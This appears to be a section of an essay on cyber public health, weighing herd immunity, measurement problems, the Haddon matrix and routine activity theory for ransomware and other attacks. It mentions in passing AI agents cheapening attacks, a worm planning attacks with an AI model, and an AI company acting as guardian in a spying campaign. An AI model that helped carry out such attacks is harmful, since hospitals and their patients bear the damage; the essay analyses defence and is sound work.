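If 800 of 1,000 organisations were protected, an attack that spread at random would miss nearly all of the other 200. But an attacker who searches for unprotected organisations could find all 200, because the attacker can reach each one directly over the internet without going through the protected ones. With 67% protected, random spread would still die out eventually, but the attacker could find all 330 unprotected organisations.

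Widespread protection might still help by making unprotected organisations more expensive to find. If checking one organisation costs $1, finding an unprotected one costs about $3 when 67% have protection and $100 when 99% do. That could put off someone running a small fraud, but not a gang hoping for a $200,000 ransom. AI agents may also make each check cheaper.

Even for self-spreading malware, the 67% figure is based on the assumption that every machine has similar connections. Real networks often have a few hubs with very many connections. *Least Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* describes research showing that infections can persist in many such networks however slowly they spread, but that protecting the hubs can restore a threshold rate of spread below which infections die out. Attackers can also take advantage of hubs. In *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (2016),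 when an attacker has taken the best-connected machines, a defender needs to hold at least as much of the network as it otherwise would, and often more, to clean it up.

Vaccination models can still help allocate protection against random spread. A theorem in *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) implies that each extra copy of anti-virus software in a region prevents fewer infections than the one before. That is a reason to avoid concentrating all the protection in one region, provided that the attacker isn't choosing where to attack.

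### Which other failures matter?

Herd immunity can work against pathogens because they have no aims, but it fails against an attacker who searches for targets. An attacker can look for a hospital with poor backups or wait until its security staff are on holiday. A flu virus adapts only through variation and selection. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021) explains that natural selection works in small steps, while engineers can make longer leaps. Attackers can make such leaps too. They can also change targets or methods in response to a defence, which is the problem Cox identified in risk formulas.

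The comparison with infection fails seriously here because attackers, unlike pathogens, have aims, choose their victims and react to defences. The comparison with injury largely holds, since people who shoot or stab others also have aims, choose their victims and react to locks and guards. Coupland's model includes intent for this reason. A conventional worm is an intermediate case, since its author has aims but the program follows fixed rules after release. A worm that plans each attack with an AI model would fit the infection comparison less well, even though it would still spread.

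The population at risk causes trouble for both comparisons, as it did for the study of journalists. Shostack, in *Cybersecurity Public Health*, gives the example of a security company's report that 16% of its incidents came from manufacturers. If manufacturers make up 32% of its customers, their rate of incidents is half the average. If they make up 8%, it is twice the average:

16 / 32 = 0.5 and 16 / 8 = 2

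The report didn't include the share of customers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether manufacturers are unusually safe or unusually exposed.

Choosing what to count is also difficult, as participants in the New York workshop found. Shostack and colleagues note that nobody knows how many computers are in active use if televisions, cars and doorbells are included. But this problem is partly practical. The researchers who studied ransomware deaths, for example, could use a reasonably good list of American hospitals. The comparison with public health should work best where a similar list exists.

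Cyberattacks are also hard to measure because companies may not detect them, or may hide them for fear of lawsuits or lost customers. Shostack and colleagues say that nobody knows how many data breaches in 2024 went undetected or stayed secret. Williams and Donnelly note that victims of violence often hide it too, and that fear and discrimination added to the burden of people with HIV. Health authorities have long dealt with under-reporting, partly by requiring doctors to report certain diseases. Requiring companies to report cyberattacks could also help, although companies have more reason to hide their own breaches than doctors have to hide their patients' diseases.

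Attackers also have an information advantage that pathogens lack. Dykstra and Yurcik observe that an attacker can try a method on many targets and learn what works, while each defender usually sees only the attacks on its own systems.

### What the advocates reply

People who work on cyber public health accept that the comparison with disease is imperfect. Dykstra and Yurcik call it "imperfect but instructive", and Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, acknowledge the limits of comparing a cyberattack with a pandemic. People in the field mainly want to copy public health's methods of defining populations, measuring outcomes and testing interventions, which don't require cyberattacks to behave like germs.

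This reply answers the objection about aims fairly well, since researchers can measure whether a defence reduces losses even when intelligent attackers are trying to get around it. The reply is less convincing on herd immunity, which Dykstra and Yurcik use to argue that markets will underinvest in security. They reason that an organisation with good defences forces attackers to develop new methods, which makes attacks on everyone else more expensive. That may be true of a new and costly attack. But a gang that gives up on one clinic and attacks its neighbour has made the neighbour worse off, which doesn't happen when someone gets a measles vaccine. Governments may have good reasons to pay for security in both cases, but they would need to spend the money differently.

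The advocates' best evidence comes from public health. American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900, and Dykstra and Yurcik attribute about 25 of those years to advances in public health. This shows how much measurement and prevention can achieve, but clean water and vaccines produced much of the gain, and it is uncertain whether computer security has anything as effective.

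There is less evidence on cyberattacks. Dykstra and Yurcik mention that organisations which install patches faster have lower risk, and that email authentication reduces forged messages. The patching result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect the many other things that careful organisations do well. Dykstra and Yurcik also list three points of consensus from the New York workshop, although CyberGreen warned that its record of the day did not represent a consensus.

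Shostack and colleagues want the United States to create a Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics to collect and publish consistent data on attacks. Some progress may be possible sooner, because federal agencies must already disclose breaches and their spending on security is public. *The Goals of Cyber Public Health*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests starting with those agencies. Shostack wrote there that, as far as he knew, nobody had analysed this data. The study of ransomware and hospital deaths, which he cites elsewhere, is probably the best example so far of what researchers can learn this way.

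### Can a victim be wiped and restored?

Dykstra and Yurcik think that one difference from medicine strengthens their case. Investigators can examine a compromised computer, wipe it and restart it, which they can't do with a patient. Researchers can therefore try a defence, measure the result and try again more quickly than in medicine.

This is a good argument about machines. A researcher could build 100 identical copies of a small network, install a defence on half of them, attack them all and repeat the experiment the next day, which no hospital could do in a medical trial. The researcher would also know the size of the population and have a record of every failed attack, information that is usually missing for real incidents.

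But most of the harm in the incidents described so far didn't happen to machines. Vastaamo could have restored its server in an afternoon, but strangers would still have had its patients' therapy notes. Victims can't confirm that a thief has deleted stolen data, because a copy can exist anywhere. Outsiders can sometimes freeze stolen money, as they did for Binance, but nothing can bring back a patient who died during a ransomware attack. Shostack also mentions photographs and messages that exist in only one account or on one device.

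An experiment that counts infected machines would therefore measure a substitute for the harm that matters, a problem Taback warned about at the New York workshop. A defence might halve the time that computers are unusable without preventing the theft of records. Researchers could instead use experiments on copied networks to choose promising defences, then follow real organisations to see whether fewer people are harmed.

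Trial results may also not last. Attackers have little reason to find a way around a new defence if only 5% of hospitals use it, but a strong reason if 95% do. A trial with a few hospitals could correctly find that the defence works and still give a poor estimate of its effect across a whole country. Bacteria also become resistant to widely used antibiotics, but attackers can learn about a defence by reading about the trial, which bacteria cannot do.

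### The Haddon matrix adds time and surroundings

William Haddon, an American doctor and road-safety official, developed an injury-prevention tool that covers some of what the three determinants leave out. Epidemiologists traditionally explain a disease in terms of a host (the person who falls ill), an agent (such as a virus) and an environment in which they meet. Williams and Donnelly describe how, from 1970, Haddon applied this model to injuries, with energy as the agent. In a car crash, for example, the driver's body absorbs more mechanical energy than it can withstand.

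His matrix sets these factors against three phases: before, during and after the event. Good brakes can prevent a crash, a seat belt reduces the injury during it, and a fast ambulance reduces the harm afterwards. Cyberattacks have no obvious equivalent of energy. The closest is probably the attacker's control over a system or possession of its data. With that change, the matrix for a ransomware attack on a hospital might look like this:

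| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host: the hospital and its patients | Repair flaws; keep offline backups | Switch to paper records | Restore systems; check on patients whose care was late |
| Agent: the attacker's access and tools | Restrict AI help with attacks | Cut the intruder's connection | Cancel stolen passwords |
| Environment: everything around them | Require hospitals to report attacks | Send ambulances elsewhere | Share what investigators learned |

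The first two rows fit the three determinants fairly easily, but the third doesn't fit any of them naturally. Whether a neighbouring hospital has spare beds isn't part of the attacker's intent or means, and it is a stretch to call it a property of the victim. It counts as vulnerability in the model only because Coupland defined vulnerability as the whole potential to suffer harm.

The phases are even more useful. Classifying real incidents by the three determinants left out slow detection in the Claude tests, the freezing of Binance's stolen assets and the speed of repairs to PHP, all of which concern what happened after an attack began or a flaw became known. The matrix would also separate deaths during a ransomware attack from the later deaths that researchers linked to new security measures, and the two groups of deaths call for different remedies.

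However, the matrix has no separate place for intent. That suits car crashes, because a seat belt works the same way whether or not the other driver meant to hit someone. Later researchers extended the approach to violence by adding the people who threaten or transfer the energy. An analyst of cyberattacks would need to add the attacker in a similar way, or the matrix would not distinguish a faulty update from a deliberate attack.

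### Routine activity theory adds guardians

Routine activity theory, a model from criminology, also resembles the three determinants. The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979. They held that a crime such as burglary happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target come together with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence makes the crime harder or less attractive, such as a neighbour who is home during the day.

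Crime in the United States rose after the Second World War although living conditions were improving. Cohen and Felson argued that this happened because people were spending more time away from home and owned more valuable goods that were easy to carry. Crime could therefore rise even if the number of people who wanted to steal did not. The same reasoning applies when hospitals put more of their work online.

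In routine activity theory, a motivated offender roughly corresponds to intent, and a suitable target overlaps with vulnerability. But a target with good defences can still be suitable because it is valuable. The theory covers means in less detail, so it would be a poor guide to how much damage a better tool can do. It mainly addresses whether and where a crime happens, whereas Taback and Coupland tested how severe attacks were, so the two approaches could work well together.

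The original theory also required the offender and the target to be in the same place at the same time. An online attacker can be in another country and can leave a program to act later, so a network connection must replace the meeting. Guardians still matter, but this change weakens predictions about dangerous streets or times of day.

Guardians also fill a gap in the three determinants. A hospital's own security staff can count as part of its vulnerability, but the model doesn't include outsiders who intervene. Anthropic was a guardian in the spying campaign, as were the companies that helped to freeze Binance's stolen funds, but the Claude tests had no guardian.

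Recording guardians would also clarify what changes when attackers switch to a downloadable AI model. The attackers' aims, the model's capabilities and the target's flaws might all stay the same, but the AI company would no longer be a guardian.
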